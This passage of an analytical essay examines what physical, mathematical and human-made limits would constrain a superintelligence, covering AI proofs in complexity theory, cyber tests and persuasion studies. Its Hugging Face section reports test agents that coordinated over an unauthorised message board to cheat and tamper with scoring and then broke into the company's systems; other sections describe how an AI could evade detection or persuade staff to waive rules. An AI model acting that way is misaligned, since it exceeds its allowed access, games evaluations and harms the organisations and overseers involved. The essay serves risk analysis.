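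Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. An observer could find out which by waiting long enough. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2408 possible states, so this exception is useless in practice.

### How much room the limits leave

Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and by the second law of thermodynamics the lost disorder has to reappear elsewhere as heat. The minimum is

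energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A chip that draws 2 kilowatts and completes 10^15 calculations a second uses 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per calculation. If a calculation erases 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, the minimum energy physically required to erase them would be about 700,000 times lower. Engineers could then double the efficiency of chips another 19 times before reaching that minimum. They might get below it with reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

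Present technology is much closer to some physical limits than to others:

| Limit | Present technology | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light, for signals | Optical fibre carries signals at about two-thirds of the limit | 1.5 times |
| Speed of light, for travel | The fastest spacecraft, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06% of the limit | About 1,600 times |
| Energy for erasing a bit | The chip described above | About 700,000 times |

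The speed of light would hinder a very fast mind. A message sent along the Earth's surface to the far side and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than people, like the prisoner in Vinge's locked house, the wait would feel like 37 hours. Such a mind could think quickly in one building, but if spread over several continents, its parts would have to work largely on their own.

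The energy limit allows far more computing than the human brain does on the same power. The brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at the minimum energy per bit. If all hundred billion neurons fired 300 times a second, which is faster than they actually fire, they would send 3 × 10^13 signals a second. The same power could therefore erase more than 200 million bits per signal. Nobody knows exactly how much computing a signal in the brain does, but each signal would have to do an enormous amount for the brain to be close to the limit.

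These limits therefore rule out infinite intelligence without ruling out intelligence far above the human level.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a perfect model gives bad forecasts if the starting measurements are slightly wrong. The forecast horizon, the time before the errors become too large, is

horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error)

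Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the initial temperatures are off by 0.1 °C and a forecast is useless once it is off by 6.4 °C, the error can double six times, which gives a horizon of 12 days. Because of the logarithm, better measurements add surprisingly little:

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecasts |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
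| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 billion times | 60 |

Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10^55 times more accurate. Forecasting the real atmosphere is probably even harder. Edward Lorenz, a pioneer of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to the larger scales. If so, each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

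How much chaos limits prediction depends on the system. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but forecast errors take millions of years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

Chaos also limits prediction much more than control. Some fighter aircraft are unstable in flight, and nobody could predict their path for long if no one adjusted the controls. Onboard computers keep them steady by making many small corrections every second, each of which requires predicting the aircraft's motion only a fraction of a second ahead. A superintelligence that could keep intervening would rely less on long forecasts, though it would need the equipment and authority to intervene.

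### Forecasting contests

Nobody can calculate a doubling time for errors in forecasts of elections or wars, but forecasting contests give some idea of how well people and machines can predict such events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won it before.

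Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

We would expect a tie if both teams had reached a ceiling. Suppose the available information justifies a 70% chance that something will happen. One common scoring rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the error, which gives an expected penalty of 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.22 for a forecast of 60%. No forecaster with the same information can expect to do better than 0.21, so a superintelligence would also tie with anyone who said 70%.

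But we'd also see a tie if the bots were passing the human level on their way up, which fits well with how quickly they closed the 20-point gap. Two near-ties in a row are slight evidence of a plateau. A better test would be whether the next generation of bots beats this one on the same questions, since we can't tell from a tie with humans how much better than humans bots could become.

Any ceiling on forecasting accuracy also depends on what the forecasters know. A mind that had read every relevant document might give a 95% probability to an outcome that others put at 70%. If the outcome is a government decision, the minister about to make it may not need to forecast it at all.

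### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1998 Nielsen noted that almost none of the important questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently had been settled. He expected the answers to show what a dominant AI could not do. AI systems have since answered some of these questions, and in October 2026 one of their answers removed a limit.

The limit concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes it as a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "A on, B off, C on", and you satisfy it by putting at least one switch in its named position. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be translated into this form.

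Checking a proposed setting is easy, but finding one that works may be very hard, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and 100 have about 10^30. Before October 2026, the best methods with a guaranteed running time needed roughly 1.31^*n* steps for *n* switches. For 100 switches that is about 5 × 10^11 steps, far fewer than 10^30, but each extra switch still multiplied the work by 1.31.

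In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, better methods might slow the growth, but it would remain exponential.

An internal Claude model found a method that breaks the hypothesis on 16 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), it had no human input and produced 14 million tokens of output, perhaps a hundred books' worth. OpenAI announced its own refutation in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October, before Anthropic published. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main term in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

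2^(O(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*))

The O hides a constant factor, but the exponent for each switch, log log *n* ÷ √log *n*, still shrinks towards zero as the number of switches grows. The hypothesis required it to stay above some fixed positive number.

It shrinks extremely slowly. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms in base 2, the exponent per switch is:

| Number of switches | Exponent per switch |
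|---|---|
| 2^10 (about 1,000) | 1.05 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 0.02 |

Trying every setting has an exponent of 1, and the older methods have an exponent of about 0.39. On these figures, the new method would become faster than the older ones only at around 2^500 switches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the algorithm's actual parameters and got a far larger number. On any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules), OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to use its new method.

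Practical programs for such puzzles instead guess a few switches, follow the consequences, and learn a new rule from each contradiction. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. The discovery overturned a belief researchers had relied on for 27 years, but it has not let anybody solve a practical problem they couldn't solve before.

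People understood the result quickly, although Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, as 许 reports. Two computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of only 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively. A simple refutation was evidently much easier to find once people knew that the hypothesis was false.

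### What lost support

Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive other limits, proving that if it was true, some other problem must also be hard. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis supported further results of this kind. It implies the weaker hypothesis, so it was disproved at the same time.

One affected problem is finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. Computer scientists had shown that this takes exponential time if the original hypothesis is true. Like the hypothesis, that limit no longer holds, because one can translate the problem into 3-SAT with a number of switches that grows only in proportion to the number of people, and then use the new method.

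Other limits lost their support without being refuted. The strong version implied that nobody could compute edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another, much faster than the standard method does. That method takes about *n*² steps for texts of length *n*. Researchers have lost an important reason to think edit distance is that hard, but it may still be. As Fortnow points out, a hypothesis can fail without its implications being false.

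Fortnow had discussed the risk ten years earlier in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He listed the strong hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture among assumptions that nobody could be completely sure of, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

AI settled both within three weeks of each other, removing one supposed limit and strengthening the other. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is as hard as solving 3-SAT exactly.

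Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a second conjectured limit, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Determinants can be calculated quickly using only addition and multiplication, but the new proofs show that there is no equally quick way to calculate permanents.

But a proved limit can be far below what the best known method needs. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound for an *n* by *n* table as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) operations, whereas the best known method takes about 2^*n*. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound for a table of 1,000 by 1,000 is about half a million operations, fewer than the million numbers in the table. The best known method takes about 10^301. A superintelligence could improve greatly on that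 method and still be far from the proved limit.

### Why P versus NP is still open

If P ≠ NP, some puzzles with easily checked answers have no quick method of solution. A method is quick if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the puzzle's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The number of steps in the new method for 3-SAT grows far faster than any such power, so the method doesn't show that P = NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP can be true even if the hypothesis is false.

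The method also helps little with many other hard puzzles. Translating a route-planning problem into 3-SAT takes many more switches than there are cities. If 50 cities became 2,500 switches, even a method much faster than the new algorithm, taking only 2^√2,500 = 2^50 steps, would need at least as many steps as the direct methods already take.

The usual evidence for P ≠ NP is that many people have looked for a quick method and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) calls this "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. A more persuasive reason, according to the post, is that a quick method for 3-SAT would give a quick method for every problem in NP, including thousands that people in different fields have tried to solve separately. The post says plainly that this isn't a proof.

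*Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, its models had solved under 10% of the problems they were given, and none of the results brought a solution to P versus NP closer. Fortnow still expects that question to need new techniques that AI will not find by itself. He also says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his own proofs.

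### Hard problems and good enough answers

Some critics of superintelligence rely heavily on such limits. A 2025 essay published by the investment firm Pebblebed argues that hard problems will constrain any machine, however smart, just as they constrain people. The essay acknowledges that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, but treats the small chance that P = NP as unimportant. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes the related argument that interacting variables produce more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate.

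No mind can search every possibility, but a mind can be powerful without doing so. Chess has far more possible games than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet the chess program Leela beats grandmasters after examining a tiny fraction of them. A delivery company that wants a short route will hardly notice if the shortest possible one is 1% shorter. Fortnow writes that existing tools can often solve practical cases of supposedly hard problems or get close to the best answer. He says he is running out of real-world problems, other than breaking codes, for which people would still need P = NP.

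Encryption is different because its designers choose hard cases, and because a nearly correct key will not decrypt a message. A superintelligence that could solve the mathematical problems behind encryption would gain real power over people who depend on encryption.

### Lattice cryptography

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in common use, so governments are moving to systems based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The owner of a secret key has a good description of the grid, which makes it easy to find the grid point closest to a given location, while everyone else has a bad description that makes this very hard. Designers often give the grid extra structure to make keys smaller, but attackers may be able to exploit that structure.

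On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on these systems, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

The attack would let a quantum computer solve certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but slower than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, *n*³ is 10^9 steps, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10^30, and 2^*n* is about 10^301. The quasi-polynomial method takes far fewer steps than the exponential one, but at 10^15 steps a second it would still take about 30 million years. Real attacks have different constants and exponents, so these numbers only illustrate why a much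 better method may still be too slow.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

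The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a precise mathematical claim, and its refutation had no practical effect. The lattice attack left the standards in place but weakened the reasons for trusting them, which may matter more. Designers can often respond to this kind of partial damage. If the best attack on a system takes 2^128 steps and someone finds one a thousand times faster, the new attack takes about 2^118 steps, and longer keys can restore the margin. However, longer keys do not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded under shorter ones, and no practical key length would help against an attack that was fast at every key length.

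### How far to trust a limit

A proof that no method exists rules out even methods that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a conjectured limit rests on people's failure to find a method, which may only reflect how people think. Many talented researchers worked on 3-SAT for decades, yet a machine found in one run what they had missed. Long human failure is therefore weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do than about what people will do next year. It is still evidence, since OpenAI's models also failed to solve most of the problems they were given in October.

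A proved limit holds only when the assumptions behind the proof are true. For example, mathematicians have proved that nobody can break the one-time pad, an old method of encryption. The sender combines each letter of the message with a letter from a key, which the proof assumes is random. If an eavesdropper intercepts three encrypted letters, all 17,576 possible three-letter messages fit them equally well, each with a different key. A superintelligence could only guess at the message from what it already knew about the sender.

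The proof assumes that the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. In the 1940s the Soviet Union printed some pages of its keys twice and used both copies. This reuse, rather than any flaw in the mathematics, allowed American codebreakers to read part of its secret traffic.

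## Rules made by people

Rules made by people hold only because people or machines enforce them. Soviet printers broke such a rule when they used one-time pad key pages twice. This didn't disprove the pad's security, because the proof applies only when each key is used once. A superintelligence couldn't send a signal faster than light, but it might get past a password, persuade a clerk to ignore a procedure, or obtain a licence by applying for one.

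### What holds a rule up

Banks let only the owner of an account spend the money in it. Cleverness weakens some of the things that support this rule more easily than others.

| Support | How it works in a bank | What a cleverer opponent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Passwords, vaults and limits on transfers | Find a flaw that nobody has noticed |
| Detection | Staff and software look for unusual payments | Make the payments look ordinary |
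| Punishment | Courts fine or imprison thieves | Hide who did it |
| Habit | Clerks follow the procedure without weighing each case | Invent an emergency that seems to justify an exception |
| Consent | Shops and customers accept the bank's records of who owns what | Very little, because millions of people would have to change their minds |

When one support for a rule is weak, another can make up for it. A shop window is a poor barrier, but few people smash one because someone might see them and most would never consider it.

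The economist Gary Becker modelled part of this in 1968. In a simple version of his model, a person who cares only about money breaks a rule when

*pG* > *c* + *qF*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *c* the cost of trying, *q* the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty. Suppose a break-in would bring $10,000 and has a 5% chance of success, so an attempt brings in $500 on average. If each attempt takes $2,000 of skilled work and carries a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine, the attacker loses $2,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $100 and the attacker lives where no court can impose the fine, each attempt makes $400 on average. The attacker is no more skilful than before, but breaking the rule is now profitable because the costs that deterred it have fallen.

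Somebody can get past a human-made rule in three ways. They can break it, persuade its enforcers to waive it, or get the people with authority over it to change it.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how well they can get past security barriers without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of AISI's hardest test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI did not leave a weak route for the models to find, as it had in earlier tests, and a security firm and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped make the network harder to attack.

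| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The title refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. The first row dates from April, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the easier network. Britain's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until next year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

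Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model that got in 78% of the time would still get in on all twelve runs about once in 20 sets. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually well controlled, because the network, the goal and the starting position were the same and only the model changed. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before. These reasoning and learning skills count as intelligence, and they made the difference between never getting in and getting in on all twelve runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with more time or different instructions.

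### The missing defenders

Zero Energy had barriers but hardly any other supports. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. One of the usual protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

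An example with invented numbers shows how much a security team could matter. Suppose each attempt to get into a network has a 5% chance of success. If nobody is watching, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts gets in 92% of the time. Now suppose that defenders notice 10% of attempts and shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt is then twice as likely to get the attacker shut out as to succeed, so the attacker gets in only a third of the time, even with no limit on attempts.

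A more intelligent attacker can change both its chance of success and its chance of detection. With a 20% chance of success and a 2% chance of detection per attempt, it would get in 91% of the time. AISI's test provides evidence only about the chance of success. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a larger budget might have improved the results. That is a fair description of the models' abilities against an unwatched network, but an alert security team might well have stopped some of the runs.

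GPT-6 Astra also did worse against real products than against the simulated company. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated "elite", the top category.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' security skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarises the findings under the same title.

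About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick or tamper with the scoring. They had no plan to take over the company and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people.

The agents broke several human-made rules at once: the separation between them, the rules of the test and Hugging Face's control over its own systems. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents worked together towards goals they could not have reached alone. Some ended their own runs early to collect information for the others. This coordination supports the idea that copies of an AI could supply their own workforce,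 without the authority Patel thinks a leader needs to get many people to cooperate.

The agents' judgement was much less impressive than their teamwork. Hundreds of capable agents spent days on a nonexistent problem because they believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. Greenblatt writes that they were mistaken.

The break-in also didn't require the ability to beat Zero Energy. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Real organisations can be easier to enter than a network that experts spent five months building and securing.

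METR's investigators looked only at the agents' behaviour, mostly over one week. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the agents got into the systems they attacked. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so people had about two months to notice this and stop it before the attack.

Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, but courts can punish the company that runs it. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (reported by the *Los Angeles Times*). If such suits succeed, punishment will restrain AI by pressuring the people who can strengthen its safeguards, which may be the only way punishment can work on AI.

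### Why ordinary precautions still stop most attacks

Criminals have started using AI agents too. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked increase in such attacks from September. The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. They worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that the NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

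That fits Becker's model better than it fits a story about superior minds. Attacks that used to cost too much become profitable, and attackers exploit organisations that were never secure. The NCSC's chief executive, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, blames vulnerabilities that people have "tolerated for far too long" rather than new methods of attack. His agency calls the cause "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026).

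The NCSC's and AISI's findings concern different attackers, so they don't conflict. Most criminals were not using anything like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. Zero Energy followed many of the practices the NCSC recommends, and it was compromised in every completed run. The NCSC can also count only attacks that somebody notices, so an attacker skilful enough to stay hidden would be missing from its figures. In response to AISI's test, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier models had changed "the risk calculus for all organisations".

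Defenders can use AI as well. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks attackers will benefit more for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began from a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender may first need a budget, a manager's approval and, in a hospital, a night when staff can do without the computers.

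### Software with a proof

Most software is secure only in that nobody has found a way in yet, which is weak protection against a mind that searches better than people do. A proof gives much stronger protection. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the ready-made components programmers use to build larger systems. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

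Such proofs used to take too much work for nearly everybody. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. At that rate, proofs for 123 components of the same difficulty would take almost 2,500 person-years. Many of the libraries are much simpler than seL4, so the work saved is less than that, but still very large.

A proof can show that part of a human-made barrier will hold. For one software library, a proof shows that a certain kind of test program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often exploit memory errors, but within the proof's assumptions, no attacker can cause one, however intelligent.

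As with the one-time pad, the guarantee holds only if those assumptions do. The proof for that library covers programs that do one thing at a time and inputs below the size limit. It does not cover other software on the same computer, a stolen password or an employee who lets an attacker in. It would not have prevented AISI's mistake either, because people had misconfigured the network. Martin reports that in most of the cases last summer in which AI models reached real systems during security tests, they used basic means such as passwords left exposed.

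Intelligence matters a lot in breaking a good barrier, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models shows. But the number of flaws to find, and whether anybody is watching, depend on how much the defenders spend and how quickly they act. If proofs became cheap enough to cover whole systems, extra intelligence would eventually stop helping an attacker against the software, though it might still help against the people who use it.

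### Talking people out of a rule

Vinge's prisoner escaped by giving his slow-thinking masters "helpful advice". An AI system that could reliably persuade people would not need to break its restrictions, because it could persuade someone to lift them.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a study that AISI helped to run, is among the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI. The experiment covered 707 issues and 19 language models. After the conversation, each participant rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade.

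A typical conversation moved people by about 9 points. Combining the methods that worked best raised the average shift to about 16 points, and to 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 40% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Training the model specifically to persuade | Up to 51% more persuasive |
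| Giving it the best instructions | Up to 27% more persuasive |
| Training it with ten times as much compute | About 1.6 points more |
| Tailoring its arguments to the person | Less than 1 point more |

The most persuasive instructions told the model to supply as many facts and as much evidence as it could. Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation were more persuasive but less accurate, and in the most persuasive combination about 30% of the claims were wrong. The models won people over by producing relevant claims faster than a person could look them up, not through any apparent secret insight into human psychology.

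Opinions about politicians may be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could persuade voters before the 2024 US presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters about 10 points.

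### Do more capable models persuade more?

Larger models persuade more, but the advantage grows slowly. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.6 points, going from 9 points to 20 with compute alone would take about 7.5 million times as much. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), tested messages from 24 models on about 26,000 Americans. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, because small models sometimes wrote messages that weren't.

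But compute is an imperfect measure of intelligence, because better algorithms also make models more capable. Two versions of GPT-4o released several months apart differed by 3.5 points, more than twice the expected gain from ten times the compute. Special training also made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one. Developers therefore seem able to train persuasion as a separate skill, as Patel suggested when he doubted that practice at coding would produce a politician. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and a line fitted to those models may not predict much about a superintelligence.

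Changing an opinion on a survey is also much easier than getting someone to hand over a key. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In one study they discuss, participants had to give up nothing in some of the tests and very little in others, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity. People often give to charity without any persuasion.

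In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. People followed Claude's suggestions more often than those of the human persuaders, whether the suggested answer was right or wrong, and they earned less when Claude misled them.

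This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the participants did not know they were acting against their interests, and the sums were small. But an attacker can rely on the same ignorance. A clerk who sends money to a fraudster usually believes the payment is genuine.

### One clerk or two

How much damage persuasion can do depends heavily on how many people have to agree. Suppose an AI system has a 0.5% chance of persuading any given employee to break a security rule, and the company has 1,000 employees:

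- If any one of them can let it in, it succeeds 99.3% of the time.
- If it must persuade two particular people separately, it succeeds once in 40,000 attempts.

An AI system half as persuasive would still get into the first company 92% of the time, while one twice as persuasive would get into the second company once in 10,000 attempts. The choice of rule affects these odds far more than a fourfold difference in persuasiveness.

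These figures assume that the employees decide independently. In practice, the first person to become suspicious might alert the rest, which would make the AI less likely to succeed. The AI might also improve its chances by persuading one manager to pressure the other. A company can guard against that pressure by having the two managers check the request through different channels, such as a phone call to a number they already have.

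By requiring a second signature, people can make persuasion much less useful without becoming any harder to persuade. This slows decisions, though, and they may be tempted to drop the second signature when they are busy. Getting past a rule that needs the consent of thousands of people would take more than ordinary persuasion. An election is one example, although a small shift in opinion can decide a close one.

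### A prescription from the state of Utah

AI systems can also gain power without breaking or evading a rule, when people with the authority to change the rule do so. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in *Becker's Hospital Review*, reports that in October Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

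The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and human supervision loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

These numbers limit how much the state can learn before each step. If doctors find no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, that limit falls to about 0.6%. This may be low enough for acne cream, where a bad choice will rarely do lasting harm, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill someone.

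Great intelligence would not have helped the system much here. A model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still have to wait for the same 500 patients, and it could not lawfully prescribe anything without the state's approval. The system has its authority because Utah's officials accepted an argument from human companies about cost, convenience and safety, and the state can withdraw its permission.

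Regulators do sometimes withdraw a company's permission to operate. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo. Regulators took away its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Rules can also get stricter as automation spreads. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new measures that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

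### The argument over delegation

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how far such grants of authority should go. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

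Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All of them treated the transfer of power as something for people to decide. If people choose to hand over authority, a superintelligence doesn't need to outwit anyone. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, by contrast, an AI prepares in secret and then acts against human resistance.

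Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but becomes less clear as tasks add up. Deciding one person's claim for disability benefits is a single task, but a system that decides every claim in a country, with officials approving 99.9% of its decisions, largely determines who gets help, even though the law still gives that power to the officials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that wherever a human has to approve every decision, that person will either approve decisions without real scrutiny or lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer other controls, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and limits on what each system can access.

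Intelligence still matters in this route, because people are more willing to delegate to a system that makes better decisions. Competition adds pressure, which is why Vinge predicted that bans on superhuman machines would fail. A hospital that rejects a cheaper and more accurate system may lose patients to one that uses it. Hospitals might then feel unable to refuse, even though each would be adopting the system lawfully and by choice.

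The same pressure can make authority difficult to take back once it has been granted. Utah could end its acne pilot tomorrow, because the state still has plenty of doctors who can treat acne. If AI did nearly all the prescribing for twenty years and medical schools stopped teaching doctors to prescribe, the state would still have the legal right to end the arrangement, but it would have to train new doctors first. Governments can avoid this by paying people to keep practising work that machines do better, though they would have to defend the expense every year.

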